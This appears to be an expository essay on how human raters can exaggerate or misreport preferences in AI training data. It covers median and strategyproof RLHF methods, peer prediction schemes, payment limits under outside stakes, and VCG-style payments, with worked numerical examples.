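The median does not reflect how far the other raters are from it. If the three raters who want −3 wanted −10 instead, the average of honest ratings would fall from 1.1 to −1, while the median would stay at 3. The median also does not reflect how much each rater minds missing their favourite level.

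The median can leave raters worse off overall than averaging does, even when everyone exaggerates under averaging. Suppose each rater's loss is the squared distance between the result and their favourite. With honest ratings, the average is 1.1 and gives a total loss of 72.9, while the median gives 109. When everyone exaggerates under averaging, the result is 2, as the previous section showed, and the total loss is 81, still lower than the median's.

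A developer can get the same result of 2 without the exaggeration. In some of Moulin's rules, the developer takes the median of the raters' reports together with a set of fixed numbers. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call these fixed numbers phantom voters. Renault and Trannoy's formula for the outcome of strategic averaging is one of these rules, with its nine fixed numbers as the phantom voters. So the developer could ask raters for their favourite levels and apply the formula directly, and nobody would gain by lying. But the rule would still ignore distances, so the result would be 2 even if the three raters at −3 moved to −10.

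According to *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015), Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule for this kind of question is a median with added voters if it treats all raters equally and is efficient, meaning that no other level would be better for everyone. Moulin assumed that the rule uses only raters' favourite levels. Border and Jordan show that this follows from strategyproofness and unanimity, so here too a developer can't design a rule with both properties that uses the intensities.

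Border and Jordan also consider questions with several dimensions, such as bluntness and length. If what a rater wants on one dimension never depends on the level of the other, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must settle each dimension separately. But some raters may want blunt answers only when the answers are short. Border and Jordan prove that if preferences can interact in this way, even slightly, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

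### How one rater can ruin a model

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to training from comparisons. They describe each answer by d features, which might include accuracy, length and bluntness. Each of k raters has a weight for every feature, and a rater's benefit from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Each rater makes n plain choices between answers, with the usual Bradley-Terry inconsistency. The developer can estimate the weights from these choices, so a rater can overstate a weight by choosing as someone with stronger preferences would. The goal is a *policy*, a way of answering every request, that maximizes the raters' average benefit.

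They first show how a method that estimates each rater's weights and then maximizes the total can go wrong. Here is a numerical version of their example. Nine raters care only about accuracy, and the tenth cares only about a trace of humour, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares whether an answer rhymes. Answer A is accurate, with no humour or rhyme. Answer B is inaccurate, has 0.01 of humour and rhymes almost perfectly.

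If everyone is honest, A wins with a total benefit of about 9. If the tenth rater instead pretends to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 9, B's reported total becomes slightly higher than A's (the example sets A's accuracy just below 1 to ensure this), so the model gives answer B. The tenth rater gains 0.01 and the other nine lose all their benefit.

Although contrived, the example shows that a manipulator can do damage out of proportion to what they gain. It works only if B combines a feature the manipulator wants with one nobody cares about, and if one rater can claim as much weight as the other nine combined. A tighter cap on individual influence would prevent this particular harm, and the video-rating platform Tournesol limits each rater's influence for similar reasons.

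Could a better method avoid both manipulation and loss? In the worst case, no. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can fall short of the best possible average benefit by at least

(k − 1)/k,

on a scale where the best average is about 1. With ten raters the shortfall is 0.9.

The proof treats the training problem as an election. It uses one request with many possible answers, each with its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. Each rater gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite answer, just under 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either always follow one rater's ranking or choose from at most two fixed answers. Suppose it follows rater 1, whose favourite is worthless to everyone else and whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. With k raters,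 the average benefit is then 1/k, although the second choice would have given nearly 1. If the method is limited to two answers, all the raters may find both almost worthless. For methods that use chance, the bad case resembles the one with 1,000 voters, in which everybody shares a second choice that the lottery hardly ever picks.

This is a statement about the worst case. If raters mostly agree, even a dictator does little harm.

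### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do. They assume that the policies span a box, meaning that the model can set each feature anywhere between its lowest and highest level, whatever the levels of the other features. They then propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.) It works as follows:

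1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the rater might plausibly have. The range is wider for features about which the comparisons reveal little.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Do this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the benefit it would bring under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic step, and it discourages policies that look good only because of estimation errors.
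5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, this method would be strategyproof. The best policy raises a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and lowers it to its minimum if the median is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A rater who wants more bluntness already has a positive weight, and making it larger cannot turn a negative median positive. With an odd number of raters, the median has the same sign as most raters' weights, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

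In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error can flip a sign. This leaves a little room for manipulation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the amount that rater i can gain by lying is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons by each rater. The developer can choose δ, the chance that the guarantee fails. κᵢ (kappa) measures how badly rater i's comparisons cover what the model could do. With a single feature that the model can set between −1 and 1, κ is 1 if the answers in each pair differ by 1 on that feature, and 10 if they differ by 0.1. Raters cannot change κ, because it depends on which answers they see, not on which they choose.

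The bound shrinks slowly as each rater makes more comparisons. Ignoring the constant, κ and the logarithm, it is about 0.77 with 15 features and 25 comparisons per rater. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,500 comparisons per rater, whereas HelpSteer3's raters averaged roughly 20 to 30.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of the best policy when the raters are honest. The bound has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic and coverage factors. Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

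They conclude that with enough raters and data the method approaches the best policy. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight as raters join, and their proof relies on a lemma that it does. The lemma holds when the weights are distributed symmetrically but fails when they are skewed. Suppose two-thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and one-third give it −3, as in the earlier example with three raters. The average is −⅓, so the model should minimize the feature, but the median is 1, so the method maximizes it. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this.

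The box assumption is also demanding. Detailed answers tend to be long, so a model can't set detail and length independently. Without a box, a rater can profit by giving up one feature to get more of another. Suppose the model can only choose between answer A, with 0.5 of humour and 0.5 of detail, and answer B, with 0.75 of humour and no detail. Three raters have these weights:

| | Humour | Detail | Prefers |
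|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 1 | B (3 against 2.5) |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 | B (0.75 against 0.5) |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 | A (1.5 against 0.75) |
| Median | 1 | 1 | A (1 against 0.75) |

A wins under the median weights, although two of the three raters prefer B. If rater 1 pretends not to care about detail, the median weight for detail falls to 0 and B wins. B would have won an ordinary vote between the two without anyone lying.

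### Voting question by question

Wojtowicz and colleagues develop that alternative. They also describe preferences by weights on features, but in their method the votes are on the requests that the finished model will receive, not on the features. For each request, the developer uses each rater's reported weights to work out which of two answers the rater would prefer, and counts this as one vote however strong the preference is. A rule then sets the probability of each answer from the votes. It can be a majority vote, a two-thirds requirement or any other rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. They call such rules *voting by issues* and prove that all of them are strategyproof.

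The proof is that a rater's total benefit is a sum over requests, and on each request the rater controls only one vote between two answers. Voting for the preferred answer never hurts the rater, and an honest report casts every vote that way. If the rule also counted strength of preference, raters could gain by scaling up their weights, as the previous section showed for training on inconsistent choices.

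One rule in this family gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. This produces the same expected benefits as a random dictatorship, in which the developer picks a rater by lottery and lets that rater decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model, rather than a separate one for each rater, can reproduce the lottery exactly or as closely as the developer likes by giving different answers with the right frequencies.

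Hylland's theorem allows only random dictatorships, but majority voting on each request is also strategyproof here because raters' preferences are more restricted. Hylland's raters may rank whole outcomes in any way. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, a rater's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each request, so no rater can want a blunt answer to one question only if another question gets one too. Border and Jordan needed the same kind of independence between dimensions.

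The possibility results do not contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerns a single request with many possible answers, because both results divide the decision into separate two-sided issues, in which a feature goes up or down or a request gets one of two answers. Voting on requests works without the box assumption, but only if every request has just two possible answers. A real chatbot can answer in countless ways, and once a request has at least three answers that raters may rank in any order, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies even to that single request.

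Kleine Buening and colleagues start from noisy choices and accept a small incentive to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the developer already has each rater's reported weights, and look for rules with no such incentive. Their guarantee therefore does not cover errors in estimating the weights. When estimation is perfect, though, both methods keep only the direction of each preference.

### The strongly affected minority

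Suppose a hundred raters help decide whether a chatbot should repeat gossip about private individuals. Ninety-nine find the gossip slightly entertaining and get a benefit of 1. The hundredth is its subject and loses 500. Repeating the gossip lowers total benefit by 401. A majority vote allows it every time, and a random dictatorship that gives each rater an equal chance of deciding allows it 99% of the time.

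No choice of lottery weights solves the problem in general. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any weights fixed in advance, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves as small a share of the best total benefit as one likes. The developer cannot wait to see who is badly affected and then give them more weight, because raters would then have a reason to claim that they are badly affected. (The losses that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured on real preferences, which a later section covers, were more limited.)

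They also propose protecting such people directly by maximizing total benefit without letting any rater's benefit fall below a set floor. In effect, this gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. But the developer must know how badly each rater would be hurt, and can learn this only from the rater's own report. If the floor allows each rater to lose 1 unit, a rater who doubles every reported strength can actually lose at most half a unit.

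## Scoring raters against each other: how peer prediction works

Under the rules in the previous section, a rater's only reward was influence over the model. A developer can also pay raters, and if exaggerating lowers their pay, people with strong and mild preferences may again have reasons to report differently. But it is hard to tell which ratings are exaggerated, because nobody can look up how much better a rater really found an answer. *Peer prediction* avoids this problem by paying each rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports.

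Researchers designed most of these methods for raters who care about their pay but have no interest in the result. Even those raters may misreport, either to save effort or because they would earn less by reporting an unpopular view.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest method, *output agreement*, pays two raters if they give the same report. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. The rule is easy to explain and requires no statistics to run. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species.

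Unusual opinions disappear in the same way. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are poor, and raters mark each one "like" or "dislike". Suppose also that 85% of raters like a good answer and 45% like a poor one. A rater who dislikes an answer suspects that it is poor, but still sees a 54% chance that another rater will like it. If matching the other rater pays $1, "like" earns this rater 54 cents on average and "dislike" earns 46. So the rater marks "like", and the developer doesn't learn that the rater disliked the answer.

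According to *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017), for output agreement to work, each rater must believe that a peer is most likely to report the same thing the rater saw. This belief is reasonable when two people count the customers in one restaurant at the same time. The condition fails for a customer who is unhappy with a popular product and assumes that most buyers are satisfied.

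### Paying for a good prediction

The numbers in the example come from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in a journal in 2005), which introduced the peer-prediction method. The method treats a rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will say. The developer calculates that a rater who likes an answer should expect a 71% chance that a peer likes it too, while a rater who dislikes it should expect a 54% chance that a peer likes it. The rater then earns the logarithm of the probability that this forecast assigned to the peer's actual report. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the table adds $2 to each payment.

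| Rater's report | Peer reports "like" | Peer reports "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| "Dislike" | $1.38 | $1.22 |

A rater who dislikes the answer now expects $1.31 for saying so and $1.25 for pretending to like it. A rater who likes it expects $1.40 for saying so and $1.33 for lying. The logarithm is one of several *proper scoring rules*, formulas that pay forecasters best, on average, for stating the probabilities they believe. The scheme has a truthful equilibrium but is not strategyproof, because honesty pays best only if the peer is honest too.

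The developer has to know how common good answers are and how often raters like good and bad ones, and the raters have to accept those figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. They also warn that a rater may know something about the peers that the developer doesn't, for example that most of them are economists. The rater may then adjust their rating to bring the developer's forecast of the peers' ratings closer to the rater's own forecast. Miller and colleagues propose asking raters for such knowledge separately.

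### When everyone says the same thing

Suppose all the other raters say "like" every time, without reading. A rater who joins them earns $1.66, and one who says "dislike" earns $1.38, so this too is an equilibrium. It pays more than the $1.37 that honest raters average. Always saying "dislike" is also an equilibrium, though it pays only $1.22. These are *uninformative equilibria*, in which the reports contain no information about the answers. They exist because a rater's real opinion helps to predict a peer's report only if that report depends on the answer.

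In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) leave such equilibria in place but choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. They prove that this is generally possible when there are two possible reports.

A fine is a simple adjustment that can do this without weakening the incentive to be honest. Suppose there are ten raters, and each loses 50 cents whenever the other nine all give the same report. No rater can affect their own fine, so it doesn't change their incentive to report one thing or another. But if everyone always says "like", each rater now earns $1.16, while honest raters, who all agree only occasionally, average $1.31.

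Kong and colleagues' method requires one of the two reports, "like" or "dislike", to be more common than the other. If they were equally common, raters could all swap the two words and produce exactly the same pattern as honest raters.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, for which the developer doesn't need to know what raters believe about one another. Each rater gives a report and also predicts what share of raters will give each report. The report then scores

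ln(actual share of raters who gave it ÷ share that raters predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average over all raters. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

In the running example, suppose the answer is poor and everyone is honest. "Dislike" gets 55% of the reports, but the average prediction for it is about 37.5%, so it scores 0.38. "Like" gets 45% of the reports, below the average prediction of 61%, so it scores −0.30. If the answer is good, "like" scores 0.22 and "dislike" scores −0.73. A rater who dislikes the answer thinks there is a 79% chance it is poor, and so expects to score 0.15 by being honest and −0.19 by lying.

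This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A rater with an unusual view may know it is unusual, but should still estimate that it is more common than other raters think.

The raters must start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and there must be a great many of them. Kong and colleagues note that honesty is strictly an equilibrium only with infinitely many raters. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the report than honesty does, though some may give an equal one. Raters must also make a prediction with every rating, which adds work.

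### Comparing answers to different questions

Raters usually judge many answers, and in 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this to separate real agreement from luck. Their method pays two raters for agreeing about the same answer and subtracts an amount based on how often their reports on different answers match.

In the example, honest raters agree about the same answer 62.5% of the time and about two unrelated answers 54.5% of the time. At $1 per match, honesty earns the difference, 8 cents per answer. Raters who all say "like" every time earn nothing, because they agree 100% of the time in both cases. A rater who dislikes an answer also earns more by saying so, because "dislike" matches the peer 46% of the time, against 35% by chance, while "like" matches 54% of the time, against 65% by chance. Raters who all swap the two words still earn 8 cents per answer, so they have no clear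 reason to do it.

In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to any number of possible reports. Their method, *correlated agreement*, pays raters when their reports on the same answer form a pair that occurs more often than it would by chance, even if the reports differ. The developer needs to know which pairs these are, but can estimate them from enough ratings. No other strategy earns a rater more than honesty, and strategies that ignore the answers earn strictly less.

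If one rater says "slightly better", a peer is probably more likely than usual to say either "slightly better" or "much better". If "much better" makes exactly the same peer reports more likely than usual, correlated agreement pays the two grades identically. A rater can then turn every "slightly better" into "much better" without losing pay, so even a tiny stake is enough to make exaggeration worthwhile.

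Zhang and Schoenebeck note in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* that these methods' guarantees assume that a rater uses the same strategy on every task. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) adapted correlated agreement to tasks of different kinds and tested it on data about local businesses. Honesty still earned the highest reward when 20% of the raters coordinated on a strategy such as always saying "yes", but under two rival methods some such strategies could earn more.

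Raters can also coordinate on a real but irrelevant feature of the answers. If they all pick the longer answer, their reports agree far more often than they would by chance, because length varies from pair to pair. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when raters can observe more than one such feature, no general-purpose peer prediction method makes honesty the best equilibrium for everyone in every setting.

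| Method | What the developer must know | What it requires of raters | Pay when all reports are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Nothing | They expect a peer to share their view | The maximum |
| Miller and colleagues | How one rater's report predicts another's | They accept the developer's figures | Can exceed honest pay |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing about raters' beliefs | A large crowd with the same starting beliefs, who also predict each other's reports | Zero, if they also predict it |
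| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That opinions of the same answer tend to agree | Several tasks each, with one strategy for all | Zero |
| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of reports go together | Several tasks each, with one strategy for all | Zero |

### Graded and continuous ratings

The obvious way to score a rating on a slider from 0 to 100 is to subtract a penalty for distance from a peer's rating. If the rater reports x and the peer y, the pay is

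base − b × (x − y)².

The best x is q, the average of what the peer might report. For someone with a strong opinion, q is usually closer to the middle than their own rating. If the average rating is 50, a rater who would honestly give 80 might expect a peer to give 65, and so report 65. The bonus makes strong views look weaker, which is the opposite of exaggeration but still loses the information the developer wanted.

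Miller and colleagues' method also works for sliders and corrects this. Let m be the average rating and ρ (rho) the correlation between two raters' opinions of the same answer. If opinions follow bell curves, a rater whose true rating is r should expect a peer to give m + ρ(r − m). The developer calculates this prediction from the rater's report and scores it, instead of the rating itself, against the peer's report. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, a report of 80 counts as a prediction of 65, so a rater whose true rating is 80 can safely report it. Scoring each rater against several peers and averaging the results makes pay depend less on luck.

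Miller and colleagues prove that honest grading can be an equilibrium when raters sort a continuous opinion into a few grades, provided there are only two kinds of product, good and bad. Each grade must then cover a range of the rater's confidence that the product is good, and these ranges may not correspond to equal steps in how much the rater liked it. Their paper leaves more complex cases open.

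Faltings and colleagues' peer truth serum is an alternative that works for any number of grades. It pays only for exact matches, in proportion to 1 divided by the share of past reports that gave the same grade, so matches on rarer grades pay more. In the earlier example, where 65% of reports are "like", a match on "like" pays $1.54 and a match on "dislike" pays $2.86. A rater who dislikes an answer expects $1.33 for reporting honestly and $0.82 for lying. The method works only if holding an opinion raises a rater's estimate of how common that opinion is by a larger proportion than it raises the estimate for any other opinion. Raters can differ in how far they revise their estimates, whereas Miller and colleagues' method requires everyone to revise them identically.

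### Tastes that do not predict each other

All these methods depend on one person's opinion saying something about another's. With the corrected slider, a rater who misreports by d points expects to lose

b × ρ² × d².

At b = $0.10, a ten-point lie costs $2.50 if ρ is 0.5, 2.5 cents if ρ is 0.05, and nothing if tastes are unrelated. *Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 paper on economic research with language models, states this limit more strongly: if a rater's own observation is independent of the peer report that determines the score, giving the same report every time does at least as well as honest reporting.

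This doesn't rule out all questions of taste. *Collective Revelation* says the Bayesian truth serum can handle a choice between red and white wine if the raters agree on how likely people are to prefer each. Someone who prefers red can then take their own preference as a small sign that red is popular. Miller and colleagues also suggest estimating separate figures for groups with known tastes, such as fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies.

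Neither approach helps much with the earlier example of the person a chatbot gossiped about, because other people's opinions of the gossip don't reveal how much it hurts that person. If other people's ratings stay the same whether the harm is large or trivial, no payment based on those ratings can test the person's claim about how severe it is.

### Adding a stake

Now suppose the rater also cares about the result. Return to the simple penalty on squared distance, and let the developer use the average of n ratings. The rater loses b dollars per squared point of distance from a peer's report, and values each one-point rise in the average at c dollars. Leaving out everything that the rater's report x can't change, the expected benefit is

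−b(x − q)² + cx/n.

Raising x by a small amount adds c/n per point through the average and costs 2b(x − q) per point in pay. The best report is where the two are equal:

x = q + c/(2bn).

With 100 raters and c = $50, the rater adds 2.5 points at b = $0.10 and 0.25 points at b = $1. At b = $0.10, the rater gives up about 63 cents in pay to gain $1.25 by raising the average. Without the penalty, the rater would give the highest rating on the scale.

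Adding raters reduces exaggeration, because each one moves the average less while paying the same penalty for distance. Under plain averaging, by contrast, adding raters made each rater's best report more extreme. Higher pay also reduces exaggeration, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the largest possible loss is $1,000 at b = $0.10 and $10,000 at b = $1. A developer who promises that no rater will owe money must set base pay high enough to cover that loss.

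The formula measures distortion from q, which may not be an honest rating. If all the raters want a higher average and know this about each other, each adds 2.5 points to a peer report that already includes the peer's own addition, and ratings rise until they reach the top of the scale. A developer can avoid this by scoring raters against people who have no stake in the result, if any can be found. Weak correlation also increases the distortion. With the corrected slider, the distortion is c/(2bρ²n), so at b = $0.10 it is 10 points if ρ is 0.5 and 1,000 points if ρ is 0.05.

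Multiple accounts and organised groups can distort the average more than a single account can. Suppose one person controls 20 of the 100 accounts, and the developer picks peers at random. Some of the 20 accounts are then scored against each other, and raising their ratings together brings no penalty in those pairings, so each account now adds about 3.1 points. This raises the average by 0.6 points, about 25 times as much as one account could. If the 20 accounts instead belong to 20 people with the same stake who act for their combined benefit, each adds about 62 points, or as many as the scale allows.

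Some stakes are too large for pay to match. Suppose a rater believes that each point on the scale is worth one cent to each of 100 million users, and values a user's cent as much as their own. Then c is $1 million, and even at b = $1 the rater's best report is 5,000 points above q.

### Models of peer prediction with outside interests

Miller and colleagues had already considered conflicts of interest, and observed that the developer can multiply all the payments until honesty is worth more than any outside benefit up to a chosen size. But their calculation assumed that a person gains a fixed amount from giving a particular report, as a restaurant owner's friend might. A rater's gain from steering a model also depends on what everyone else reports.

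Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020), in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, study that harder case. Customers of a web service report whether it was good or bad, and each gets a refund of R times the share who say "bad". Without further incentives, everyone says "bad" and collects the full refund. The researchers add payments from a version of the peer truth serum and prove that honesty becomes an equilibrium if the scale of these payments exceeds

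R/(nδ).

Here δ (delta) measures how strongly one customer's experience predicts another's. With R = $50 and 100 customers, the scale must exceed $1 if δ is 0.5, and $10 if δ is 0.05. As in the slider example, honesty costs less when the group is larger and more when the correlation is weak.

Everyone saying "bad" is also an equilibrium. It gets everyone the whole refund, and no scheme can make honesty more profitable without paying out more than that. Goel and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears if the payments are large enough and some customers are known to be honest whatever happens. Even a small fraction of such customers is enough, and nobody needs to be able to identify them. The model allows only two possible reports and assumes that everyone wants to push the result in the same direction. Goel and colleagues leave opposing interests, which are likely among a chatbot's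 raters, to future work.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) gives a more general condition. Peer scores can discourage lying among people whose rewards depend on each other's behaviour if every lie implies a different forecast of the others' reports than the truth does. The scoring must also leave their incentives in later rounds unchanged. Correlated agreement shows that different forecasts are not sufficient, because the payment rule must also treat the reports differently.

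### Why no budget removes the last bit of exaggeration

In the slider example, raising b shrank the distortion but never removed it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove a similar limit for any payment scheme with a finite budget in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, even when the truth eventually comes out. In their main example, a city asks experts for the probability of a severe flood within five years and uses the average to decide how much to spend on barriers. It pays the experts once it knows whether the flood happened. Some experts have ties to construction companies and gain from higher spending, while others own property that the barriers would make less valuable.

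The reason is that a proper scoring rule pays most for an honest report, so the payment curve is flat near the truth and a very small lie barely reduces the payment. But the gain from moving the decision is proportional to the size of the lie, so a small enough lie is always worth telling. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem because their customers can only say "good" or "bad", which rules out small lies.

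Let γ (gamma) be the sum of all the experts' stakes, each measured as the gain or loss per dollar spent, and let β (beta) be the budget for paying them. For small stakes, and apart from a constant, Wüthrich and colleagues prove that under any scheme there are cases in which the decision misses its target by at least

(γ/β) × sensitivity.

Sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to the experts' beliefs, and is zero only if the city ignores them. When the decision increases linearly with the average of n beliefs, with slope ℓ, the sensitivity is roughly ℓ²/n. Doubling the budget halves the bound, and halving ℓ cuts it to a quarter.

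The city plans to spend $30 million on barriers plus $100 million times the average flood probability the experts report, and has $5 million to pay 20 experts. Under the payment formula, an expert who says 90% receives about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't. An expert who also gains $1 for every $1,000 spent on barriers earns the most by overstating the probability by six percentage points. If all 20 experts have that stake, the city overspends by $6 million. Doubling the experts' pay to $10 million would still leave it overspending by $3 million.

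Wüthrich and colleagues recommend adding experts to reduce manipulation without a bigger budget. This works if the total stake stays the same, as when the new experts have nothing to gain. If each new expert brings an equal stake, γ grows as fast as n and the benefit disappears. In the flood example, each expert would still overstate by six points even with 200 experts, because the pay per person falls along with each person's influence. A chatbot whose raters are also its users seems closer to this second case.

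Manipulation is harder to limit when the target decision can jump. If the decision changes suddenly by an amount d at some point, manipulation can shift it by at least d/16, however large the budget and however small the stakes. One such decision is picking whichever of two answers has the higher total.

Wüthrich and colleagues propose the *adaptive-payment mechanism*, which keeps the decision rule as it is and puts the strongest incentives where reports matter most. Suppose spending depends on an expert's probability only between 40% and 60%. Expected pay then falls six times as steeply with the size of an error inside that range as outside it. They prove that no scheme can do much better for a family of decision rules made up of straight segments, including plain averages. Their result does not depend on the experts reaching a particular equilibrium.

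Bribes are easier to stop than personal interests because somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a construction company makes 5% profit on the barriers and offers experts a share. If the experts' pay is high enough, an effective bribe costs the company more than it brings in, so the company offers none and the experts report honestly. A budget of $100 million is enough with one expert, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100.

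Intensity ratings can rarely be compared with an outcome, as a flood forecast can. A developer could have specialists check some answers to questions of fact, but there is nothing to check for matters of taste. Gao and colleagues compared peer prediction backed by such spot checks with a simpler scheme that pays raters only according to the checks. The simpler scheme needed fewer checks because it has to give each rater individually a reason to be honest, while peer prediction has to make it worthwhile for raters to leave an attractive group arrangement.

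Wüthrich and colleagues wrote that they knew of no peer prediction model that handles outside interests, although Goel and colleagues had published one in 2020. Wüthrich's team does mention a hybrid from Daniel Moroz's 2026 doctoral thesis. In that hybrid, bribes may influence reports, but participants can challenge a result, and a costly check of the facts settles the dispute if necessary.

### Paying in influence

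A developer can also reward accurate raters with more influence and no money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose this for a model that developers retrain repeatedly, perhaps every week. In each round, raters state the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer trains on a weighted average of these numbers, releases the model and learns from customers which answer was actually better, recorded as 1 or 0. Each rater's weight then changes as follows:

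new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The step size α depends on the number of raters and rounds. With 5 raters and 100 rounds, it is about 0.12. A rater whose average squared error is 0.1 keeps 98.8% of their weight each round, and one with an error of 0.3 keeps 96.4%. By the last round, the first has about 11 times the weight of the second.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so raters who want the most weight do best to state their real probabilities. Hao and Duan also prove that the developer's average extra error, compared with following the best single rater from the start, shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. They show that it doesn't shrink towards zero if the developer uses a plain average or a median. Their simulations support these results, though they used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

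The proof assumes that raters care only about their total weight over all the rounds, not about what the model does. A rater who does care what the model does could report accurately for 99 rounds to build up weight, then use it to give an extreme rating in the last round, when losing weight no longer matters. The same assumption explains why Hao and Duan call the median untruthful, although Moulin proved it strategyproof. Moulin's voters want the result to be close to their favourite level, while Hao and Duan's raters want their own report to be the one chosen, so they try to guess what the others will report.

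The scheme also needs an answer from customers that counts as correct, and it assumes that raters treat their own preference as the probability of that answer. This assumption suits a rater who forecasts what customers will like, but a rater who honestly reports an unusual taste will keep disagreeing with the customers' answer and lose influence every round.

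## Charging for intensity: prices, budgets and quotas

Peer prediction can't test a claim of harm when other people's opinions provide no evidence about it, but a developer can still test the claim by requiring raters to give something up for a strong rating. A rater then has less reason to report a 10 for a mild preference. Raters can give up money, credits from a fixed budget, or the chance to use the top grade on another question.

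### Paying for the cost to others

The best-known price is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Raters report how much each answer is worth to them in money, and the developer picks the answer with the highest total. Each rater then pays whatever their report costs the other raters.

In the earlier example, two raters each prefer A with a strength of 1, and a third prefers B with a strength of 3. If the strengths are dollar amounts, B wins by $3 to $2. Without the third rater, A would have won and the other two would together have gained $2, so the third rater pays $2 and comes out $1 ahead. The other two pay nothing, because removing either one would not have changed the result.

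Under plain addition, one supporter of A could win by reporting 3 instead of 1. That report still makes A win, by 4 to 3, but the rater now has to pay for it. Without this rater, B would have won and the other two raters would have gained $3 between them. With A they gain $1, so the exaggerator pays the $2 difference for a result worth $1.

In general, each rater pays

(the highest total the others could have had) − (the total the others get),

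both calculated from the others' reports. A rater can't affect the first amount. So each rater does best when the developer picks the answer with the highest sum of that rater's true benefit and everyone else's reported benefit. An honest report makes the developer pick exactly that answer, whatever the others report. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and if everyone is honest it also maximizes social welfare.

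This doesn't contradict the limit that Wüthrich, York and Parkes proved for payment schemes. Their city wanted an accurate flood forecast and didn't count the experts' private gains as part of its goal. Here the developer's goal is the raters' total benefit, so a payment can align each rater's interest with that goal.

### VCG payments in model training

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several recent attempts to extend VCG payments to RLHF. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let raters divide 100% among the answers instead of choosing one. In their example, one rater gives the first answer 60% and the others give it 20%. The developer takes the lowest share any rater gave each answer and rescales these shares to total 100%, so the first answer gets 33%. If the lone rater reports 87% instead, the first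 answer gets 60%, the share that rater wanted, no matter how many other raters there are.

Their remedy is to choose the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and to charge each rater for pulling it away from the others' reports. If distance means the squared difference, this result is the average. In the earlier example about bluntness, nine raters' favourite levels average 1 and the tenth wants 2. An honest report from the tenth gives an average of 1.1 and a charge of 0.09. Reporting 10 raises the average to 1.9, which reduces the rater's own loss by 0.80 but increases the charge by 7.20, to 7.29.

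*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximizes the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Every group's rewards are scaled to the same maximum or the same sum, so a group can't exaggerate by multiplying them all. But it can still report a lower reward than its true one for the answer it likes least. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, this always benefits a group that sees some value in every answer but likes some more than others.

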